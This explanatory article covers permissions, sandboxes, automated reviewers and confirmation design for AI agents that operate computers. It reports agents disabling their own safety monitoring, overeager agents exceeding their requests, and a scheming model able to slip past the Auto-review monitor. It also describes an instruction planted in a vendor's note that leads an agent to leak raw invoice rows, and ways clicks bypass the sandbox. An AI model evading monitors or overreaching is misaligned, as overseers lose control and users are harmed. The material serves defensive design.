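macOS stops programs from viewing or controlling one another unless the user allows it, so ChatGPT needs two permissions to operate a Mac. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Screen Recording lets the agent see an application, and Accessibility lets it click, type and navigate. A person has to grant both, because the agent can't approve security and privacy prompts or log in as an administrator.

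These permissions apply to ChatGPT's desktop app as a whole, so a user who grants them for work on a spreadsheet also makes it technically possible for the agent to read a bank statement on the screen. heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* notes that an application with both permissions can do essentially anything on the computer. Keeping the agent within the programs the user has chosen therefore depends on OpenAI's own software.

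When OpenAI wrote its guide in May 2026, computer use worked only on Macs and wasn't available in most of Europe. WinCentral reported in June that OpenAI had extended computer use to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, on macOS and Windows.

### Approving applications

Even when Codex has the macOS permissions, it asks the user before it uses an application. If the user chooses "Always allow", Codex uses that application in later tasks without asking. The user can remove applications from the list of those always allowed in ChatGPT's settings, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

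An approval can easily outlast the reason for it. A traveller might choose "Always allow" for a mail program so that an agent can look for flight changes. The approval would still apply a month later, when another agent is working from an untrustworthy document. Codex may still request approval before a sensitive or disruptive action, but it won't request approval to use the mail program.

Users can also let ChatGPT control any application. A TechFinitive reviewer tried this setting in July for *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, and ChatGPT operated Spotify, Adobe InDesign, Keynote and the Mac App Store. The reviewer had left ChatGPT's other permissions at their default level, so it still asked before opening applications or writing files, to "an almost irritating level". macOS separately asked whether ChatGPT could control Keynote. The reviewer advised allowing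 any application for one specific job and switching the setting off afterwards.

Connected accounts, such as a calendar or mailbox that an agent reaches without using the screen, have their own permissions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels: ask every time, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, and take all supported actions without asking. OpenAI says that actions such as sending a message, deleting a record, changing sharing settings or making a purchase may need more review. At the second level, ChatGPT would check the calendar and search the inbox without asking, but would ask before moving a meeting.

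A strict setting for a connected account doesn't necessarily restrict what an agent can do on the screen. A user might require approval for every change made through the mail connection, but also let the agent use Chrome, where the same mailbox is already open. OpenAI warns that websites may treat an agent's clicks and form submissions as the user's own.

In Claude Code, the user can either allow an application for the current session only or deny it, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. The approval prompt lists the applications Claude wants to control and any extra permissions, such as access to the clipboard. It also warns the user about applications that would give Claude unusually wide access, such as Finder, the Mac's file manager, which can read or write any file.

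| Question | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user approve an application permanently? | Yes, with "Always allow" | No, only for the session |
| Can the agent operate a terminal window? | No | Yes, after a warning, but only by clicking |
| Can it operate a browser through the screen? | Yes, including accounts where the user is signed in | No, it can only view the page |
| Can it act as an administrator? | No | Anthropic's guide doesn't list a ban, but warns before access to System Settings |

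Claude can still book flights despite its limit on browsers, because Anthropic offers a separate browser extension for work on websites. Session approvals are safer for people who forget what they have allowed, although a session can last for many tasks. They also lead to more prompts, so someone who uses the same few applications every day may find "Always allow" worth the risk for some of them.

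### The sandbox

A *sandbox* is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes these limits from the *approval policy*, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. The limits also apply to any program that Codex's commands start, so a command can't bypass them by launching another program.

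In the default mode for local work, Codex can read files, and it can edit files and run routine commands in its workspace, which is usually the folder the user has opened. It must ask before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. A stricter mode only lets it read files, and full access removes the limits on files and the network.

On macOS, a built-in system called Seatbelt enforces the limits, while Linux and Windows use other mechanisms, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The guide also recommends starting in read-only mode if a folder doesn't use version control such as Git. Most folders of travel documents don't use it.

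The default mode restricts writing more than reading. An agent may be able to open a tax return outside its workspace but not change it, so an organisation that wants to keep certain files private has to block them separately. By default, Codex searches an index of pages that OpenAI has already collected, which exposes it less to planted instructions than fetching live pages would. The index could still contain a planted instruction, but an attacker can't change the indexed copy just before the agent reads it.

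In July, OpenAI acknowledged a bug that led Codex to wipe files from Macs, but only where it had full access, TechFinitive reported. Codex was trying to define a temporary folder and instead deleted the user's home folder, which holds all their personal files. OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex called this "an honest mistake". In default mode, the sandbox should block such a deletion until someone approves it, whatever the reason for it.

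### A click can reach outside the sandbox

The sandbox controls the commands that Codex runs, but the user's other applications run outside it. The sandbox blocks a command to delete a file outside Codex's workspace unless the user or a reviewer approves it. But if Codex clicks "Delete" in an approved file manager, the file manager deletes the file, just as it would for the user.

The same is true of the network. With network access off, a command can't upload a scan of the traveller's passport. But an agent with access to the mail program could attach the scan to a message and click "Send", and the mail program would send it over its own connection. The sandbox wouldn't stop this, though Codex might ask before taking such a sensitive action.

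OpenAI warns in its guide that changes made through desktop applications may not appear in Codex's review pane until the application saves them to disk and the project tracks them. A user who checks only the review pane could therefore miss a changed account setting. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude's computer use runs on the user's actual desktop, unlike its sandboxed commands.

This is why Codex can't operate terminal applications. A terminal runs typed commands with the user's own rights, so an agent that could type into one could use it to do what the sandbox stops it from doing directly. OpenAI also prevents computer use from operating Codex itself, since an agent might otherwise approve its own requests or switch itself to full access. The ban on administrator rights keeps an agent from making many of the deepest changes to the system.

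Terminals aren't the only applications that can run commands. Anthropic warns that access to VS Code, a popular code editor, or similar programs is equivalent to access to a terminal. Some office applications can also run small programs called macros. Banning every such application would leave an agent with little to work in, so the user has to judge which ones to allow.

Changes made through connected accounts also bypass the sandbox, because the calendar or mail provider makes them on its own servers. Codex can ask for approval before using a connected tool that is labeled as making changes, and always asks if the tool is labeled as destructive. This protection depends on accurate labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool that cancels bookings, Codex may not ask before using it.

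OpenAI advises users to keep sensitive applications closed and to cancel the task if Codex starts using the wrong window. It also suggests using a different browser for Codex if the user wants to keep browsing. If that browser were signed in only to the airline, a mistaken click there couldn't reach the user's bank or mail.

### Working on a locked Mac

A user who directs an agent from a phone may have left the computer at home. Codex could originally control a Mac only while it was unlocked, and heise called this insecure because anyone nearby could use the computer. In May, OpenAI added *locked use*, which is off by default and lets Codex work after the Mac has locked.

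Codex's locked use feature installs an add-on to the Mac's unlocking system. When a task from a connected device needs an application, Codex checks that the request comes from an active, trusted task. It then unlocks the Mac for a short time and covers every display. If someone touches the keyboard or pointer, Codex locks the Mac and won't unlock it automatically again until the user has unlocked it by hand. Other programs can't use the add-on to unlock the computer.

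These safeguards protect the Mac against a person in the room, but not against the agent's own mistakes. Because the displays are covered, nobody at the computer can notice a wrong click. OpenAI advises users to stay present for payments, passwords and changes to accounts or security settings, so locked use is better suited to searching a document or preparing notes than to rebooking a flight.

### What an organisation can add

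At home, the user sets every limit and can remove any of them, but in a company, administrators can impose rules that employees can't relax. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* calls these rules *requirements* and distinguishes them from *defaults*, which are only starting settings.

An administrator can switch off computer use or restrict it to selected applications. If two rules conflict, the one that blocks access applies. On Windows, a rule for an ordinary program identifies it by its verified publisher and product details, so renaming a forbidden program doesn't avoid the rule. Administrators can also stop employees from choosing "Always allow".

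A company can set separate rules for opening a website, uploading files to it and downloading files from it. For example, it could let an agent open an airline's site but not upload any files there. Neither an employee's approval nor an agent fooled by a planted instruction can override these rules, as long as the agent is using the browser tools the rules cover.

OpenAI (2026) described using similar rules for its own staff. Codex must stay in a sandbox, can reach expected websites, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The example settings block one site, pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. They also let Codex run some read-only commands outside the sandbox without approval.

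The protection is incomplete. An administrator can stop employees from enabling locked use on a Mac, but this doesn't turn it off on Macs where it is already enabled. On Windows, a rule against reading certain files applies to Codex's direct file tools but not to programs started from a command line.

A more serious problem is that Codex continues without the company's rules if it finds no valid saved copy and then fails to fetch them from OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. A company can reduce this risk by also installing the rules on each computer, which OpenAI supports. This seems well worth the effort for a company that handles medical records.

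### What changes when the user speaks

Speaking to an agent doesn't give it any extra permissions. OpenAI says Voice uses the tools and permissions of the selected experience, such as Work or Codex, and that connected apps keep their existing restrictions. For example, if Codex isn't allowed to edit a folder, asking it aloud doesn't change that. In a managed workspace, an employee needs access to both Voice and Work to use them together.

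But a speaker may find it harder to remember which permissions apply, because file and command permissions belong to a thread and one voice conversation can direct several threads. A traveller might have a thread for travel notes in default mode and an old programming thread with full access. If the traveller says "clean up the old files" and Voice sends the request to the programming thread, the agent could delete far more than it could in the travel thread. The user should check the thread's permissions on the screen before asking it to delete files.

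### Replacing the user with a reviewing model

An agent that stops every few minutes for approval can't do much while its user is away. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced an *automated reviewer* called Auto-review, a separate AI model that approves or denies an agent's proposed actions in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox stays the same, and the only change is that the model, instead of the user, decides whether the agent may act outside the sandbox.

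To do something outside the sandbox, Codex sends a request to the reviewer. The reviewer receives the exact action and a shortened transcript with the user's messages and relevant tool results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It has read-only access to look up missing information, but rarely uses it.

The reviewer checks for four main dangers: sending private data to untrusted places, searching for passwords or other credentials, weakening security in a lasting or widespread way, and causing damage that is hard to undo. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough authorization from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run, which is safer than how OpenAI chose to handle missing company rules.

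The reviewer checks for authorization in a written record of the conversation, and OpenAI cautions that voice transcripts may not exactly match what people said. If the transcript drops the "don't" from "don't delete the old itinerary", the reviewer might treat the error as permission to delete it.

When the reviewer denies an action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. It can try a safer method or ask the user. The turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten among its last 50 reviews. A programmer using Codex's command-line interface can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again.

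Auto-review covers commands, network requests, file edits outside the workspace, some actions in connected accounts, and a browser agent's first visit to a website. The user still decides whether Codex may use a desktop application. After the user approves one, Auto-review doesn't necessarily check each click inside it, so there may be clicks that neither the sandbox nor Auto-review covers.

### Ten thousand actions

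*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this worked inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

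Auto-review reduced the number of requests that would have interrupted someone from 720 to three. That is a 240-fold reduction in this sample, compared with about 200-fold in OpenAI's overall estimate. The sample comes from OpenAI's own use of Codex, and the proportions depend on the task and the sandbox. An agent that mostly uses websites and connected accounts might need approval much more often than one that edits code in a single folder.

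The 713 approvals show that the reviewer rarely blocks work, but not that every approval was correct. Real traffic contains too few dangerous requests to test this, so Trębacz and colleagues also used synthetic ones. They measured *recall*, the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer correctly denies. A reviewer that denied everything would have 100% recall, so recall is only meaningful alongside a figure such as the 99% approval rate on ordinary requests.

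| Test | Recall | Missed per 1,000 dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 97 |
| Prompt injection: running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% | 7 |
| Prompt injection: all categories | 90.2% | 98 |

An agent takes an overeager action when it goes too far in trying to do what the user asked, for example by deleting the original files after copying them. The reviewer missed overeager actions at almost 14 times the rate it missed the prompt injections in the second row. One likely reason is that an overeager action resembles the user's request, while an instruction to upload passwords conflicts with it. The traveller probably faces danger from overeager actions more often than from prompt injections.

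The 99.3% figure leaves out some attacks, including those that delete or tamper with data. Adding them lowers recall to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That would make the lower figure less worrying, but it also shows that recall depends on who decides what counts as dangerous.

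These rates apply only to dangerous requests, which are rare. If all seven denials in OpenAI's sample were correct and the reviewer caught 90.3% of dangerous requests, it would have missed about 0.75 dangerous requests, or roughly one per 13,000 actions. The estimate would be lower if some of the denials were false alarms. But it holds only if real dangers are as easy to detect as synthetic ones. A person running several agents all day could also reach 13,000 actions fairly quickly.

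Repeated attempts make it more likely that a reviewer will approve an overeager action. If the reviewer has a 9.7% chance of missing each version of the action, and the chances are independent, an agent that tries three versions will get at least one approved about 26% of the time (1 − 0.903³). In practice, the reviewer would probably recognize some repeats, and the limit of three denials in a row keeps the agent from trying indefinitely. Approval of another request in between resets that count, so OpenAI also has the limit of ten denials in 50 reviews.

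### Is it better than asking a person?

The argument for Auto-review is that people supervise agents less carefully than approval prompts require. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who approve commands without understanding them, sometimes from fatigue, and others who tire of the prompts and switch to full access. Some write approval rules that are far too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Python is a general-purpose language, so this rule lets an agent do almost anything outside the sandbox. One user had given standing approval to a command that starts Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

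Separating the reviewer from the main agent should also help, because the main agent is trying to finish the task and may treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, so OpenAI can test and improve that decision separately. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials, which suggests many of the risky actions weren't necessary.

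There is good evidence that Auto-review is safer than full access, because it blocks many dangerous actions that full access would allow. It is much less certain how Auto-review compares with a careful person. OpenAI didn't report how many of the same synthetic dangers people caught, and its measure of usability relied partly on requests that users had approved, perhaps including some they shouldn't have. The April tests used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Stronger models did better in OpenAI's evaluations, so a newer reviewer might miss fewer dangers.

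The user also knows things the reviewer doesn't. The reviewer might correctly find that the user asked for a plane ticket, without knowing that the user's daughter has a school play that evening. Its policy is about serious harm, such as leaking data or weakening security, which most bad bookings don't cause. Auto-review can reduce how many technical questions a user has to answer, but it's a poor substitute for asking about a choice that depends on the user's preferences.

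Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and OpenAI expects such systems never to be completely predictable. Auto-review also isn't designed to catch *scheming*, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. A scheming model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks. OpenAI recommends other safeguards against scheming, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

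Monitoring can also fail. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent's safeguards should therefore be kept where the agent can't change them. Codex's default sandbox partly does this by making certain folders read-only even inside the workspace, including one named ".codex" and the one where Git keeps a project's history. An agent can then edit the traveller's notes freely, but has to ask before changing anything in those folders.

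## When a person must confirm, and how

Sandboxes and automated reviewers can stop an agent from leaking a password, but they can't determine what a user prefers. An agent booking a flight, for example, has to ask the traveller whether they would rather fly the night before or miss the start of a meeting, while the answer can still change the outcome. If it asks about everything, though, it saves the traveller little work.

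### Which actions deserve a question

Whether a user must confirm an action depends mostly on whether they can undo it, what it costs, whom else it affects, and how far it departs from their request. For connected apps, OpenAI similarly considers whether an action can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo.

OpenAI's list leaves out actions that depart from the user's request, which users care about. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests from AI agents. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 67.3% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Some interviewees had seen agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. One had asked an agent to change a single project, and it changed others in the same workspace.

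The type of action alone is a poor guide to whether a person must confirm it. Chen and colleagues point out that a click is a simple action but can confirm a destructive one.

Asking the user to confirm an action is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents a mistake, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, is greater than the cost of the interruption. If a question takes 30 seconds and the user values their time at $60 an hour, each question costs 50 cents. Asking before the agent buys a $200 non-refundable ticket is then worthwhile if it prevents a mistake more than once in 400 times. For a private calendar entry that would take a minute to correct, asking would have to prevent a mistake more than half the time.

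This calculation includes only the user's own losses. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the person who delegates a task from people who bear the consequences without having delegated anything. A colleague whose afternoon the agent rearranges belongs to the second group. An effect on other people is therefore a reason to ask, even if a mistake would not harm the user.

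The table applies the four tests to the work trip.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Cost | Effect on others | Fit with the request | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for flight changes | Nothing changes, but the model has read the mail | None | Exposes what others wrote | Requested | Ask once for access |
| Draft a message to a client | Yes | None | None until it is sent | Usually implied | Go ahead |
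| Send the message | Rarely | Usually none | The client may act on it | Often not requested | Ask, showing the text and recipient |
| Rebook the flight | Often not | Fare and fees | People at the meetings | Requested, but with no limit on price or time | Ask, showing the exact flight and price |

Reading mail is more personal than the table may suggest. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 58.9% said they would never let an agent have their email or other personal information. The user should decide once, before the agent opens the mailbox, whether it may read their mail, since asking again about every message would add little.

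An action can also move from one row to another depending on the circumstances. Colleagues may be able to see a draft in a shared document while the agent is still writing it. If the traveller says "tell Priya I'll be ten minutes late", they have already decided to send the message, so the agent needs to ask only if something is unclear, such as which of two Priyas to write to.

### Plans, steps and classes of action

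An agent can ask for approval of a whole plan before it starts. For example, it might tell a traveller that it will check the calendar, search the inbox and change the flight if there is a clash. The traveller can then correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. But the agent makes the plan before it has looked for flights, so the traveller is approving a purchase without knowing the fare. The agent may also learn later that the plan is pointless, for instance because the meeting has moved online.

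Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. When users confirm only at the end, an early mistake can affect every later step and force them to start again.

Approving each step lets the user judge the exact action. Vellum, a desktop assistant, prompts for each action individually when it controls the computer, according to its documentation. A single task could require dozens of prompts, most of them for clicks, scrolls and typing. A user who approves actions one at a time may also lose track of where they are leading.

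Approving a whole class of actions at once saves the most time. ChatGPT's permissions for connected apps include an "Always allow" option, though OpenAI doesn't offer it to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. But the user has to imagine in advance what the approval will cover. Someone who allows "calendar changes" may be thinking of a dentist's appointment and not of a meeting with twelve guests.

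Rules that users write themselves don't necessarily solve this. Salerno and colleagues report a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on a reviewing model, and some wrote standing rules about consequences. The written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, perhaps partly because participants set most of them to "ask", which meant a person had to decide when the action came up. When asked, people approved most of the overreaching actions.

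For the work trip, the traveller could approve a plan with limits, such as "Tuesday or Wednesday, at most $150 extra, and don't move any meetings". The agent could then search, compare fares and draft notes without asking. It would have to ask the traveller what to do if no flight met the limits, and get separate approval before paying.

### A harmless step in a forbidden task

Even a careful user can approve the wrong thing if the confirmation prompt shows only the next action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent told to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Because of an instruction planted in a vendor's note, the agent fills a file called report.csv with raw rows from the invoices. Its next request is for permission to share that file with the auditor. The recipient is approved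 and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that it breaks their rule.

The researchers built an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make this visible. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect, which is that sending the attachment would give the auditor material from the raw rows. The user can open the events behind the statement. The interface doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

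To test it, they recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. That gave 960 decisions, with 120 on unsafe requests and 120 on safe ones for each interface.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
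|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With an ordinary short prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. More information mainly reduced approvals of unsafe requests, which fell by about 31 percentage points between the first interface and the last, while approvals of safe requests fell by about 6.

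It is less clear whether the Consent Ledger's arrangement of the facts helped. Participants approved 29 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 with the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the gap was 7.9 points in the ledger's favour, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Where the violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

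This kind of confirmation is only as reliable as the software that supplies the facts. Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately on 120 violations. It detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. When they let it block actions without asking anyone, one small model carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. These results support letting software block clear violations and asking the user only about uncertain cases. But when the researchers withheld part of the record of the agent's actions, the software detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. An agent that works through ordinary desktop applications could easily leave similar gaps in its record.

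### Why people stop reading

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*. Research on older software gives good reason to expect the same with agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell in which people tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. They also cite a study by Felt and others in which few Android users paid attention to permission screens or understood them. Akhawe and Felt found that the effectiveness of browser warnings also depended strongly on how they looked and worked.

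Salerno and colleagues looked for the same behaviour among people who use AI agents at work. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. When asked about changes over time, 33.6% said they had become less careful. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

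These are self-reports, so careless approval could well be more common than reported. The participants build software for a living and were recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social networks. Someone who has never used a command line might read the requests more carefully out of caution, or less carefully because they don't understand them.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. A high approval rate proves little about fatigue, though it is often taken as a sign of it, unless we know how many requests deserved approval. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved about 92% of the safe requests even with the shortest prompt. People's reports that they read less as the requests repeat are better evidence of fatigue.

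Attention does recover when something looks unusual. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. A system can use this by making the confirmation for a payment look and sound different from a routine one. It should also avoid treating a habit as a preference, since thirty clicks on "Allow" may mean only that the traveller was in a hurry.

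### Twenty-four questions an hour

Running several agents makes the problem worse because their questions all go to the same person. Four agents that each ask six questions an hour produce 24 an hour, or one every two and a half minutes on average. If the questions arrive at random, the chance that a given ten-minute period has none is less than 2% (e⁻⁴).

Hossain and colleagues measured decision times of 16.3 seconds for a short prompt and 33.2 seconds for the Consent Ledger. At 24 prompts an hour, a user would spend about six and a half minutes of each hour answering short prompts, or more than 13 minutes using the Consent Ledger. With the Consent Ledger, about one question in five would arrive before the user had finished the previous one. Neither total includes the time people need to get back to what they were doing. The Consent Ledger, the safer interface, is therefore practical only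 if the agent asks far fewer questions.

Asking the user to confirm is even harder to justify when few requests are unsafe. If one request in 100 were unsafe, the user would face 192 requests in an eight-hour day, about two of them unsafe. At the rates in the study, the user would approve about one unsafe request a day with the short prompt and one every two days with the Consent Ledger, but would also refuse about 16 legitimate requests a day with the short prompt and 27 with the ledger. In real life, people wouldn't expect half the requests to be unsafe, so they would probably refuse far fewer legitimate ones but also miss more of the unsafe ones.

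Ignoring the questions also delays the work. If an agent needs six answers for each hour of work and waits ten minutes for each answer, each hour of work takes two hours. A user who comes back from lunch may find all four agents stopped at their first question.

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. For the work trip, the four tests above require the user to grant permission to read the mailbox, make one decision about the flight and perhaps make another about a message to the client. If each agent asked only once every two hours, the user would get two questions an hour, and answering both would take about a minute even at the ledger's slower pace. An automated reviewer such as Auto-review can handle many of the technical requests.

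Agents can also save up questions that aren't urgent. In its walkthrough of desktop Voice, OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to show the latest version "and what still needs my input". A user could do this between meetings and answer several questions at once. The agent could hold a question about the title of the meeting notes until then, but a fare that expires in ten minutes would justify an interruption.

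### Spoken or on-screen approval

OpenAI doesn't allow spoken approval on the web or on phones, but its help page doesn't say whether this also applies on the desktop. Its walkthrough of desktop Voice covers starting and changing tasks by speech but doesn't mention approvals. *Hands-Free Agent Orchestration* (Vaughan, 2026) says that GPT-Live asks for approval aloud on the desktop and that a spoken answer replaces the click, but it gives no source. Until OpenAI clarifies this, users shouldn't rely on being able to approve by voice, or assume that a casual "yes" has no effect.

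A spoken "yes" can be unreliable as confirmation. As with a request, the system may misrecognize the user's answer or accept someone else's, and one short word gives speaker recognition very little audio from which to identify the speaker. The user can also mishear the question, for example by hearing a fare of fifty dollars as fifteen.

People say "yeah" and "mm-hmm" while listening to show that they are following, which makes spoken confirmation harder to identify. If the voice model says "I've found a flight on Tuesday for $85" and the traveller murmurs "yeah", the traveller is probably only acknowledging the sentence. The "yeah" may also come before GPT-Live has mentioned that the ticket is non-refundable. When two agents are waiting for confirmation, even a deliberate "yes" may not make clear which one the traveller is answering.

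Spoken details are also harder to check. A person can glance back at a price on a screen or open the airline's email, but has to remember a spoken price. The Consent Ledger showed people the restriction, the history and the evidence in one view, whereas a voice agent would have to read them out one after another. Participants in that experiment used a screen, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge the same facts by ear.

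Requiring approval on screen doesn't guarantee attention, since people approved 55% of unsafe requests when the prompts were short. It also excludes some people who can't use their hands, and a blind user may depend on a screen reader that talks over the voice model. Some users may be able to say "click Approve" through Apple Voice Control, but that is still spoken approval, and it lacks the safeguards a voice product could build in.

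A strict rule can therefore make these users less safe, because those who can't answer the questions may turn them off by choosing "Always allow" or giving an agent full access. It would be better to let people choose spoken approval, with stronger checks for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

### Making a spoken yes safer

The simplest check is to read back the key details. For a flight, these are the date, departure time, route, passenger and total price. They should come from the airline's payment page, because the agent's notes may contain the mistake the user needs to catch. It also helps to say the same fact in two ways. A traveller who expects to fly on "Wednesday the thirteenth" has two chances to notice a booking for the thirtieth, because the two dates always fall on different weekdays in the same month. Similarly, the voice model can give a price as "fifty, five-zero".

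The user can confirm a purchase by repeating its details. "Change to Tuesday for eighty-five dollars" is much harder to produce by accident than "yes", and it shows that the traveller heard the day and the price. The system should compare the phrase with the exact purchase and ask again if they don't match. People with a stammer or slurred speech may find a long phrase difficult, so they need a shorter alternative.

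A second factor asks for something besides the voice, such as a fingerprint, a tap on a watch or a code. This keeps out a bystander or a recording, though a spoken code is useless once someone has overheard it. Face recognition or an adapted switch might work for a person who can't use their hands. The right person may still misunderstand the question, so the device should also show or speak the purchase details. A bank may require its own check for a payment, whatever the assistant does.

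With delayed execution, the system accepts the user's approval but waits before acting. Even a one-minute delay on an email gives the user time to say "stop, wrong Priya". Delays suit flight bookings less well, because the fare can rise or the last seat can go. They also don't help a user who misses the announcement. If an agent says "I'll buy this in five minutes unless you stop me" while the traveller is in the shower, it will treat their silence as consent. For consequential actions, agents should treat silence as a refusal.

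An approval should also expire if the details change. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again in that case, citing work showing that the action a person approves can differ from the one an agent carries out. If the fare rises from $85 to $140 before payment, the agent needs new approval.

A confirmation should also make clear what a refusal means. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who says "no" to a Tuesday flight could mean "find another flight" or "leave my booking alone", so the confirmation should offer both options.

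### A confirmation for the flight

The example below follows the design principles of the Consent Ledger. It repeats the traveller's own words, gives the exact purchase, explains the combined effect, links to the evidence and includes what the agent doesn't know. Each button names its result, because a user in a hurry may read only the buttons.

Suppose a user has told an agent, "Rebook the flight if it clashes with a meeting." The user's Wednesday flight now lands at 9:40, and a client meeting starts across town at 10:20. Before rebooking, the agent shows the user that instruction and the clash, with links to the airline's email and the calendar entry. It offers a flight on Tuesday 12 January, leaving at 18:10 and arriving at 19:25, between the same airports for one passenger with one checked bag. It states that the airline will charge $85 now to the card ending 4417, and that the user can't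 get back the money or the Wednesday seat. It adds that the user would need a hotel on Tuesday night, which isn't booked or included in the price, and that nobody has asked the client about a later start. The user can pay and fly on Tuesday, see other flights, or keep the Wednesday flight and end the search. The agent changes nothing unless the user chooses, and it asks again if the price or flight changes.

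The spoken version has to be shorter. At 150 words a minute, this one takes about 25 seconds:

> "Your Wednesday flight now lands forty minutes before the client meeting. I can move you to Tuesday the twelfth of January, leaving at ten past six in the evening, for eighty-five dollars. You can't undo this, and you'd need a hotel on Tuesday night. To buy it, say 'change to Tuesday for eighty-five dollars'. To keep your Wednesday flight, say 'keep Wednesday'."

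## Following, interrupting and taking over work in progress

After the traveller says "change to Tuesday for eighty-five dollars", the agent may need several more minutes to finish the booking, while other agents write notes or look for a hotel. The traveller needs to know, without hearing about every click, which tasks are running, whether any is stuck or waiting for an answer, what has already changed, and whether the next step is hard to undo.

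### Speech for alerts, screens for comparisons

Speech reaches people who aren't looking at the screen, so it works well for short alerts such as "the airline wants a passport number". It works less well for comparing several tasks. Reading out 40-word reports from four agents takes more than a minute at 150 words a minute, and the listener may have forgotten the first by the time the fourth ends. A four-line list on the screen takes a few seconds to read.

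Current products report progress both on screen and by voice. In the desktop version of ChatGPT Voice, progress and finished files stay visible on the screen while the user talks, according to OpenAI. Cursor's coding agent gives short spoken progress notes and a brief answer at the end, so the user usually doesn't hear the full written reply. The user can also ask what changed or switch to another worker. Short updates are sensible, but someone who only listens could miss a warning that appears only in the written reply.

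### Sidekick

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a display for people who do something else while a computer-use agent works. The team first questioned 15 users of generative AI tools and three experts on computer-use agents. Twelve of the 18 moved to other work during long tasks, and some kept switching back to check because the tools gave little sign of progress.

While the user is doing something else, Sidekick keeps a small window on top of the others, with a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour that reflects how many actions in a row have failed. A second AI model judges whether each action worked by comparing screenshots from before and after it. The window starts green and turns yellow after more than three failures in a row, orange after more than six, and red after more than eight, when Sidekick pauses the agent.

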